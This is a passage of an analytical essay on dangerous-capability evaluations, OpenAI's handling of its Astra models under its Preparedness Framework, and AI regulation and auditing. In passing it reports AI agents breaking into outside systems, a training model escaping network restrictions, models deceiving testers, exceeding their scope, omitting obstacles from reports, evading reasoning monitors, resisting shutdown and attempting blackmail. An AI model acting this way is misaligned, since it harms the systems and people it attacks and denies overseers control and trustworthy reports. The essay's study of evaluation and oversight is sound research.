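XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because they noticed the test. AISI considers the possibility that a model noticed the test the main limitation of its Astra results too. Barnett and Thiergart had expected this problem even in tests where a model appears able to do harm undetected. A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore no more conclusive than a low capability score.

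### Whether this makes the tests alignment research

AISI designed the July test to measure capabilities, and the agents' misconduct did not change that. Many accidents reveal misalignment without being alignment research. In September, for example, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Alignment researchers may learn something from the break-in, but that does not make it research.

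The October investigations have a much better claim to be alignment research. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. To learn how failures of alignment had contributed to the incident, the researchers varied what the model knew and compared its actions with its stated reasons. This work counts as alignment research under any definition that includes understanding whether a system is aligned. It also fits Ngo's preference for research on misbehaviour and its causes better than AISI's earlier count of how many models cheated does.

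Capability tests can still be unusually useful to alignment researchers. Capability testers set nearly impossible tasks to find a model's limits, and AISI sees good reason to think that such tasks push models towards rule-breaking. By contrast, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked specifically for models sabotaging safety research and found no confirmed instance in four models. This suggests that alignment researchers should read transcripts from capability tests, but it doesn't show that those tests are better at finding misalignment, because the case study involved different models and a different kind of misconduct.

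The evidence that testers need alignment research is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. They need it to judge whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, and increasingly to run a test without harming anyone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting the conclusions of the Singapore meeting on safety research, call for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

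Testers can contain a misaligned model without understanding it. AISI says its test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. But containment can make a capability test less informative. AISI previously allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy without internet access, so the restriction does not make its success less convincing. If a future model fails under the same restriction, however, AISI will not know whether it would have succeeded with tools and information that an attacker could download.

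## How evaluation results enter developers' decisions

Defenders of dangerous capability evaluations can concede that the scores are uncertain and still argue that developers need them. A company that does not know whether its model can break into a bank's computers cannot sensibly decide how closely to guard it. The strength of this argument depends on how developers respond to worrying results. OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of what it did about its Astra models in 2026.

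### The steps of an if-then commitment

At least twelve developers have published safety frameworks that describe how test results should affect their decisions. Their central idea is the if-then commitment, which Open Philanthropy had given as a reason for funding better tests. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), writes that METR first formulated the commitment as a request to companies in early 2023, with advice from Paul Christiano and others. Painter explains that METR asks developers which abilities they would be unprepared to handle safely today. Under the commitment, if a model acquires one of these abilities before its developer has the necessary protections, the developer stops advancing capabilities until it has them.

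OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all the steps. For the highest level of cyber-attack ability, which OpenAI calls Critical, they are:

1. **Threat model.** Somebody using the model, or the model itself, exploits flaws in well-protected software to attack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
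2. **Indicator.** OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. It can add slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts using the model.
3. **Capability threshold.** A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.
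4. **Required safeguard.** OpenAI halts further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that a Critical model needs. These have to protect people while the model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.
5. **Decision.** A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, and makes a recommendation. Senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

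A high score in step 2 does not settle step 3. The Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, and has to allow for elicitation giving only a lower bound on capability. Two careful people could therefore look at the same scores and disagree about whether a model is Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum review from April 2025, describes the lower of the two cyber thresholds as vague and the Critical one as sounding extremely high. It also calls it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse. About 16 months after the review, OpenAI had a model that it believed was Critical.

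Alignment comes into the process at step 4, where OpenAI considers separately how a malicious user and a misaligned model might cause the harm. To show that misalignment would not lead to the harm, it can argue that the model cannot carry out the necessary tasks on its own, which is a finding about capability. It can also argue that the model's values are good, that the model reliably follows instructions, that people or other AI systems would catch it in time, or that it has no means of acting. The arguments about values and instructions need the kind of evidence that alignment researchers try to produce.

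### Whether a necessary input is alignment research

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that risk managers in other industries use. In analysis, they gather information about how likely and how serious a harm is. In evaluation, as they use the term, they decide whether the risk is acceptable, and in mitigation they reduce it until it is. A dangerous capability test is part of analysis, while training a model to respect its limits is part of mitigation. Mitigation depends on analysis, but that alone does not make them the same kind of research.

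A safe decision about a powerful model needs many things besides dangerous capability evaluations. When OpenAI tightened its security for Astra, for example, it improved the encryption of the model's weights. Encryption is as necessary as any test, because the other safeguards may offer little protection if somebody steals the weights, but hardly anyone would call it alignment research for that reason. If necessity were enough, checking whether a release is legal would also count as alignment research.

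If people define alignment research by its effects, a test that leads to the same decision whatever its result contributes nothing, however carefully the testers ran it.

Painter suggests a less direct effect. In his experience, a company's leaders easily come to see the teams that advance capabilities as its lifeblood, and safety and security as nice to have. Once they have written down which protections each new ability requires, they realize that unfinished safety work could one day delay the next model, and they hire more people to do that work. ARC Evals had hoped its standards would create this incentive. Painter offers this as an observation, without figures, and he is not neutral, because METR advises companies on writing these policies. Still, this is a plausible way for capability tests to lead to more alignment research without being alignment research themselves.

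### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the preceding few days and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools.

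OpenAI acted because it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, although it had not yet confirmed this. This is the cautious way to treat an uncertain result. Under its framework, OpenAI had committed to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

Only some of OpenAI's delays that summer resulted from the capability tests. In July, models had broken into Hugging Face during another OpenAI test, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, treats the break-in and the finding about Astra as separate developments. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the break-in, while the finding of 7 August had narrower effects. OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra, so a significant number of training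 and evaluation jobs were still on hold on 18 August. It also began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools. Previously, it had required this monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. In this case, a capability evaluation slowed a developer down for several weeks, although critics charge that such evaluations speed up AI. It may have slowed alignment research too. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which suggests that some of it had been waiting.

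On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack on a hardened browser that took effect when the browser opened a web page, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

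This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. It is less clear that the model meets the written threshold, which requires it to attack *many* hardened systems and handle flaws of all severities. The published examples cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it preferred not to describe, or it may have decided that a model that can do this much should count. Either way, it used its discretion to apply the stricter safeguards. A less careful company could use the same discretion to decide that the same results don't meet the threshold because they cover only three systems.

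The framework also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that fell short of its new requirements but continued some training that met them, while it was still defining and introducing those requirements. A strict reader could call this a breach, at least if the obligation began on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that the finding was provisional then and that it had announced stricter controls the same day. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because they don't know when OpenAI had a complete standard for Critical models.

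In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August, when it already had Astra. The most important part of the policy was therefore unfinished when OpenAI needed it.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, the released model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections, such as separate classifiers, were left to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber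 tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The Critical rating also made alignment more urgent. OpenAI reasoned that a misaligned model with Astra's skills could do serious harm even without a malicious user, so Astra needed a very high standard of alignment as well as monitoring. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. The capability result gave OpenAI a reason to check for this improvement before release, but no method for producing it. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running alignment projects.

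### Decisions that rested on alignment tests

OpenAI made its next major release decision on different grounds. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

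These were propensity evaluations. The decision involved no new capability threshold, and OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level, so a high cyber score alone would not have kept GPT-6.1 from its users. The decision depended on alignment tests, which is a problem for anyone who defends capability tests by saying that release decisions depend on them. Capability still mattered, because a model that exceeds its permissions is much more worrying if it can also break into hardened systems. OpenAI had said four weeks earlier that models with that ability needed a very high standard of alignment.

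An incident on September 20 had already prompted another halt. A model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since cut off those models' training environments from the live internet.

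Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The comparison with GPT-6 does not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved model, but it does show that OpenAI will release a model that has got worse in this respect if it judges the decline small enough.

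Two of the other quoted findings describe behavior that weakens the safeguards OpenAI relies on. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that such monitoring has little value where it matters most, or soon will. He accepts that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

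GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines this as having the same effect as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The 2025 framework requires only one safeguard at this threshold, a high standard of security. In response to the result, OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment. It did not delay the release, and the policy did not require it to.

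The next day, OpenAI described its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家, the company now uses safety cases and requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and it accepts that this will slow down releases. Painter had predicted in early 2025 that developers would have to move from inability arguments to ones based on monitoring, control and alignment. After that move, dangerous capability evaluations still show how much harm a failure could do. But a developer that has already rated its model Critical for cyber-attacks learns little from another high score about whether to release the next one.

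### The record of outside evaluators

Critics of evaluations claimed in 2026 that no external evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model. OpenAI's decisions that year are a partial test of this claim.

| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Break-in at Hugging Face | Incident |
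| Pause in Astra work below the new security requirements | Tests reported on 7 August | Capability |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | Tests reported on 7 August | Capability |
| Largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | The break-in and the tests of Astra | Incident and capability |
| Strongest cyber functions limited to selected testers | Critical rating on 1 September | Capability |
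| 11-day halt in training and evaluating the most capable models | Escape from network restrictions on 20 September | Incident |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Tests of honesty and of staying within scope | Propensity |

None of the seven decisions in the table is a clear counterexample to the critics' claim about external evaluations. All the tests that OpenAI names as reasons were its own. It also cites "expert assessments" of Astra without identifying the experts, so some of them may have been outsiders. The table would refute the same claim about evaluations in general, because at least three of the decisions followed from capability tests and one from alignment tests.

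OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, includes alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, and AISI's evaluation of how well people can monitor the model. AISI found that the model often attacked software outside the scope of its task. If any external result was going to postpone the launch, this was a good candidate, but OpenAI released the model anyway. This does not mean that OpenAI ignored the result, since AISI had tested the model without the classifiers that protect the public version.

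Outside evaluators have so little effect partly because OpenAI's framework gives them no power to stop anything. OpenAI works with third parties if it decides that a model needs deeper testing and if a suitable tester is available. The Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent opinions, which become part of the evidence. Timing also limits outside evaluators' effect. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol only in its final form. Two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, AISI published its finding that the model could break into the Zero Energy network.

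The claim is also hard to prove, because evaluators often report privately and a company that changed a safeguard after such a report might never say so. Whether the claim holds also depends on what "constrained" means. A counterexample would be much easier to find if the word covers a developer fixing a weakness found by an outside tester than if it covers only limits on who can use a model. The 2026 record supports a narrower claim, that OpenAI has not publicly attributed any of its main pauses or restrictions that year to an outside evaluation.

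OpenAI had its own evidence and acted on that, which weakens the argument that METR's and AISI's tests are necessary inputs. The two organizations may have influence in other ways. METR helped invent the if-then commitments under which OpenAI rated Astra, so it affected the August 2026 decisions through the policy's design, whether or not any of its scores affected them. Outside tests also let people check a company's account of its own model. For example, AISI's results for Astra were less favorable than OpenAI's.

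### Vague thresholds and weaker promises

OpenAI responded to Astra more decisively than most developers' written policies would suggest. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores.

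The weakest area was analysing and evaluating risk, which is also the area that matters most for capability tests. It includes deciding how much risk to accept and translating that into measurable thresholds. Even the combined best practice scored only 39% in this area, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A perfectly accurate test can still leave the decision open if the developer has not said what result would be too dangerous.

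The companies were also vague about what they would do. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. They tended to promise to develop safeguards later, as OpenAI did for its Critical level, rather than specify them in advance. A low score means that outsiders would have trouble predicting what a company will do, or showing afterwards that it broke a promise. It does not prove that the company would act badly, because the review assessed only what the companies had written.

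Painter sees a similar weakness in how companies report their tests. A developer can publish pages of results as a general exploration of what its model can do, without claiming that the model failed at a certain level of difficulty and is therefore below the threshold. He wants independent researchers to check whether the tests are good enough to support such a claim, and worries that otherwise nobody may read the results closely.

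Setting thresholds in advance nevertheless has wide support. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly by Chinese researchers, recommends that developers set thresholds and then test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

Competition makes such thresholds hard to keep. The early proposal that Painter describes let a developer continue if it believed that the risk from other companies' models was already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. The developer would have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell the public how serious the danger had become. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first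 find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

The review of the twelve frameworks warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards decline across the whole industry. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger but don't remove it, because a company that only has to do better than its least careful rival can lower its standards as that rival does.

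Anthropic, which scored highest in the review, has since weakened its main promise. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The same test result can now lead to different decisions depending on how well other companies' models are doing, which the test does not measure. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on.

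The change also weakens the indirect connection between capability tests and alignment research. Painter said companies hire more safety staff because missing safeguards could one day stop them from building the next model. If a company in a close race would build the model without those safeguards, its leaders have less reason to fund the research in advance.

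## Whether evaluations help or hinder regulation

A company that writes its own safety policy can also weaken it. Many supporters of dangerous capability evaluations therefore hope that laws will make developers act on the results, and they think evaluations give officials something definite to regulate. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations support the wrong kind of governance. The adviser wants governments to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, because it could cause human extinction. The paper says that Apollo Research, METR and AISI have drawn money and attention away from that goal, and that they test the companies' models for free.

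### What Apollo Research expected from the law

Apollo Research tests models for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, focusing on deception. The critical essay relies heavily on Apollo's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), which explains how outside testing might prevent a catastrophe. Testers could identify a dangerous model before its developer released it or connected it to the internet. They could also show that a model had, for example, superhuman hacking ability, which might persuade officials to require safety measures or slow AI progress.

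Apollo listed eight assumptions that this plan depended on. The first two were "Regulations demand external, independent audits" and "Regulations demand actions following concerning evaluations". The essay's author replies that no such regulation exists, and concludes that evaluations are not worth much until governments ban dangerous capabilities.

Apollo presented the assumptions as conditions on how the future would go, and did not claim that the regulation already existed. It acknowledged that auditors could only make recommendations, which developers could ignore, but wrote that if these recommendations did not lead to safer systems, "there is not much point in doing audits". The author is therefore right that Apollo's case depends on somebody acting on the results. But the author treats regulation only as something evaluators need in advance, which is less convincing because Apollo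 also expected evaluators' findings to help bring it about.

Several readers defended evaluations on similar grounds. One said that lawmakers struggle to require a test that nobody yet knows how to run. They could instead create a powerful agency and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will and may produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little. Another reader argued that if competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to require companies to work with them.

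The author also claims that evaluations crowd out campaigning for stronger laws. This is plausible, since the same donors and staff could support either, but the essay gives no example of a donor or campaigner who chose evaluations instead. One defender of evaluations believed that evaluators had often helped get AI laws passed, but also gave no example.

The author doesn't object to every kind of test. ControlAI's campaigners use Palisade Research's findings on models that resist shutdown and Anthropic's findings on models that attempt blackmail. The tests behind these findings are closer to propensity evaluations than to capability tests. The author considers the findings more useful for campaigning than most of what the evaluation organizations publish.

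### What current laws require

Readers also replied that regulation does exist, citing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among other examples. Illinois has since passed a law that requires outside audits.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it does not require an outside tester. The accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary, adds external evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the Act, the European Commission can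 appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

California relies more on companies' own policies. The main section of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they define and assess capability thresholds. For each new model, they must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. A company could meet the last requirement by reporting that no outsider was involved. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

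New York's amended RAISE Act is very similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists safety frameworks and transparency reports among the duties that New York, California and Illinois share.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. The law therefore covers both misuse and misalignment.

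From 2028, each of these companies has to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. The auditor does not have to test a model. A company that set its capability threshold far too high could still pass the audit if it followed its framework.

| Law | Capability test | Outside tester | Action on the result |
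|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required for models with systemic risk | Generally required of companies that sign the Code | Developers must mitigate systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | Required indirectly, through the company's framework | Not required, but the company must report any involvement | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | Much as in California | Not required | Much as in California |
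| Illinois's SB 315 | Required indirectly, through the company's framework | An outside auditor of compliance from 2028, but no outside tester | Whatever the company's framework promises |

The state laws can make a voluntary if-then commitment legally binding. If a company's framework promises to pause work on a model above some threshold, the company must pause. But it can change the framework, and in Illinois it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers.

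The essay's claim that no such regulation exists is therefore too strong, especially for the EU. A narrower claim is true of the three American laws: none sets a level of ability at which releasing a model becomes illegal, or lets an outside evaluator's finding stop a release. Illinois forbids large developers from deploying a model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

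Illinois is some evidence that regulation becomes easier as testing matures. It adopted annual audits the year after California dropped them, and it requires auditors to have access to experts in frontier model safety, which makes sense only if such experts exist. But the two states could differ for many other reasons. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Their support probably made it easier to pass, though it may also mean that they expected the law to change little about how they work.

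An audit requirement can also do harm if legislators define it badly. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same concern and adds that the number of audit providers has to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Illinois has given the industry about 18 months to do this.

### Who has to prove what

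The essay also accuses evaluators of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023, leading AI experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely this is and how to make advanced systems safe. The essay considers this enough reason to stop the research until companies prove it will not kill everyone. Evaluators, in its view, instead let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

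One reader replied that in common-law countries, an activity is generally legal until legislators restrict it, so people who want AI regulated have to make the case for it. The reader compared this with American drug regulation. Companies could once sell almost anything as medicine. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, the government gave the Food and Drug Administration much more power and required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. The reader believed this could not have happened without earlier regulation, and hoped evaluations would similarly help make AI regulation possible.

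This explains who has to persuade legislators, but the author is more concerned with who has to provide evidence about a model. A law could require developers to provide that evidence and still use evaluations. In an invented example from the discussion of failed tests, a model that certainly tried and failed still had a 9% chance of having a dangerous ability. A law that banned only models shown to be dangerous would allow its release. A law that required developers to bring the probability below 1% would block the release until the developer found better evidence. OpenAI applied something like the stricter rule to itself when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical abilities.

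Capability tests fit the more permissive law better, because a low score cannot prove that a model is safe. Apollo Research accepted this in 2023, and the essay quotes AISI's statement that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". If developers had to prove that a very capable model was safe, they would usually also need evidence about its alignment or their control over it.

The state laws take an intermediate position. Developers have to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results, but nobody has to prove a model safe or dangerous before its release. The Californian law states that the legislature intends to create more transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). Illinois also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks of using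 their models internally. This partly addresses the author's concern that the greatest danger may come during development, when the public has no access to the model.

Another reader thought that even accurate evaluations could do harm by reassuring people. If an evaluator tells an official that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe, the official may become complacent and later wish that somebody had pushed harder. The reader suggested that it might be more cooperative to share mainly the information that makes people take burdensome precautions, but admitted that this was not a solid basis for decisions. Withholding reassuring results would also be risky for evaluators, because officials who found out would have less reason to believe the alarming ones.

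### Whether evaluators are independent

An evaluator's findings are less useful to a regulator if the company can influence them. The essay points out that AI companies decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and what they may disclose. METR's chief executive said in an interview that its early work did not amount to "meaningful oversight", partly because non-disclosure agreements left METR without formal permission to raise the alarm. People at evaluation organizations also told the essay's author that they could not publicly criticize AI companies without losing access.

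These accounts are anonymous, and the public record is mixed. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and AISI published unfavourable findings about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Evaluators can evidently publish some unwelcome results and keep working with the companies, but outsiders cannot know what evaluators decided not to publish.

Apollo itself had identified this incentive. It expected auditors of advanced AI to depend on a few large customers, and feared that they would become "sycophantic" to avoid losing them, as financial auditors had before the 2008 crisis. It proposed that regulators choose the auditors. The Illinois law forbids the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year.

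Evaluators' ties to AI companies are another concern. Several senior people at METR and AISI previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the essay's author thinks evaluators will share the companies' assumptions and hesitate to criticise friends or possible future employers. A defender replied that expertise is scarce, that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise, and that evaluators should be judged by their actions rather than their connections. The author answered that people conceal things, so connections are useful evidence even if they prove nothing. One reader suggested a remedy that would satisfy both sides, a competent evaluation organization with no ties to the companies' social circle, but the scarcity of expertise makes such an organization hard to build. In the meantime, Illinois requires auditors to list the people involved in an audit and disclose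 their conflicts of interest.

### How much access an evaluator needs

Even a fully independent evaluator may learn little without good access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes the one below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Give the model prompts and see its answers and reasoning, including versions without safety training | Minimal, such as the system prompt and brief statements about internal test results | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
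| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune the model on any data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Substantial, such as detailed descriptions of internal evaluation methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change the model's internal activations and control how further training works | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data | The most accurate estimate, and whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims |

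At AL1, a low score gives only basic assurance. AL2 makes a low score more informative, partly by allowing fine-tuning. Access to probabilities also saves time. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving the right one-word answer to a question. An evaluator who sees only its answers would need 100 attempts on average to get a correct answer, whereas one who sees the probabilities can read the 1% directly.

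AL3 lets evaluators search the model's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They can also compare their results with the company's complete records, and see whether a poor score came from a weak model or a weak test. This evidence would matter most if a law made developers prove that a model lacked some ability.

More access also creates risks for the company, because an evaluator might leak trade secrets or use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site, and that AL2 is achievable now. They acknowledge that they based their levels on public information, and that people can reasonably disagree about what the EU Code means by "appropriate". The evidence for white-box methods came from open models, because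 no developer had yet let outside evaluators try them on a closed one.

All three levels are based on evaluators having at least 20 business days, which the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, which was too little time for even the lowest level.

Access and independence are separate problems. An evaluator with full access could still be afraid to criticise the company. A company could also give very little access to an evaluator who is willing to criticise it. Illinois guarantees its auditors all the materials they reasonably need to check compliance, but they might have no right to fine-tune a model to test its limits.

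### Valuable work that may not be alignment research

The essay's arguments are about whether evaluations are valuable, and none depends on whether they are alignment research. An Illinois auditor who finds that a company has ignored its own threshold might help prevent a disaster without studying what any model is trying to do. Even if evaluation organizations delay stronger laws, as the essay argues, AISI's investigation of why Mythos 5 attacked real people would still be alignment research under most definitions.

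Apollo Research gives separate reasons to think that evaluations help alignment researchers. One is that audits may give researchers more time by delaying new models, as OpenAI's own tests of Astra did. But a shortage of computer chips would also give them more time, and it would not be alignment research.

Apollo's other reason, which is more specific to alignment, is that good tests could turn it from a "single-shot" into a "many-shot" problem. Without them, a developer might discover that a model is misaligned only after releasing it, so its first attempt to align the model would have to succeed. With them, it could detect the failure, change the training and try again. However, the tests have to show whether the alignment method worked. Dangerous capability evaluations do not show this, but they can show how much harm a failed attempt might cause, and therefore how safely the developer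 can try again.

Deeper access to models could bring dangerous capability evaluations and alignment research closer together. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* says the organization wants to establish both that a system shows a behaviour and why. With white-box access, an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability could look for the reason, which alignment researchers would also want to know.
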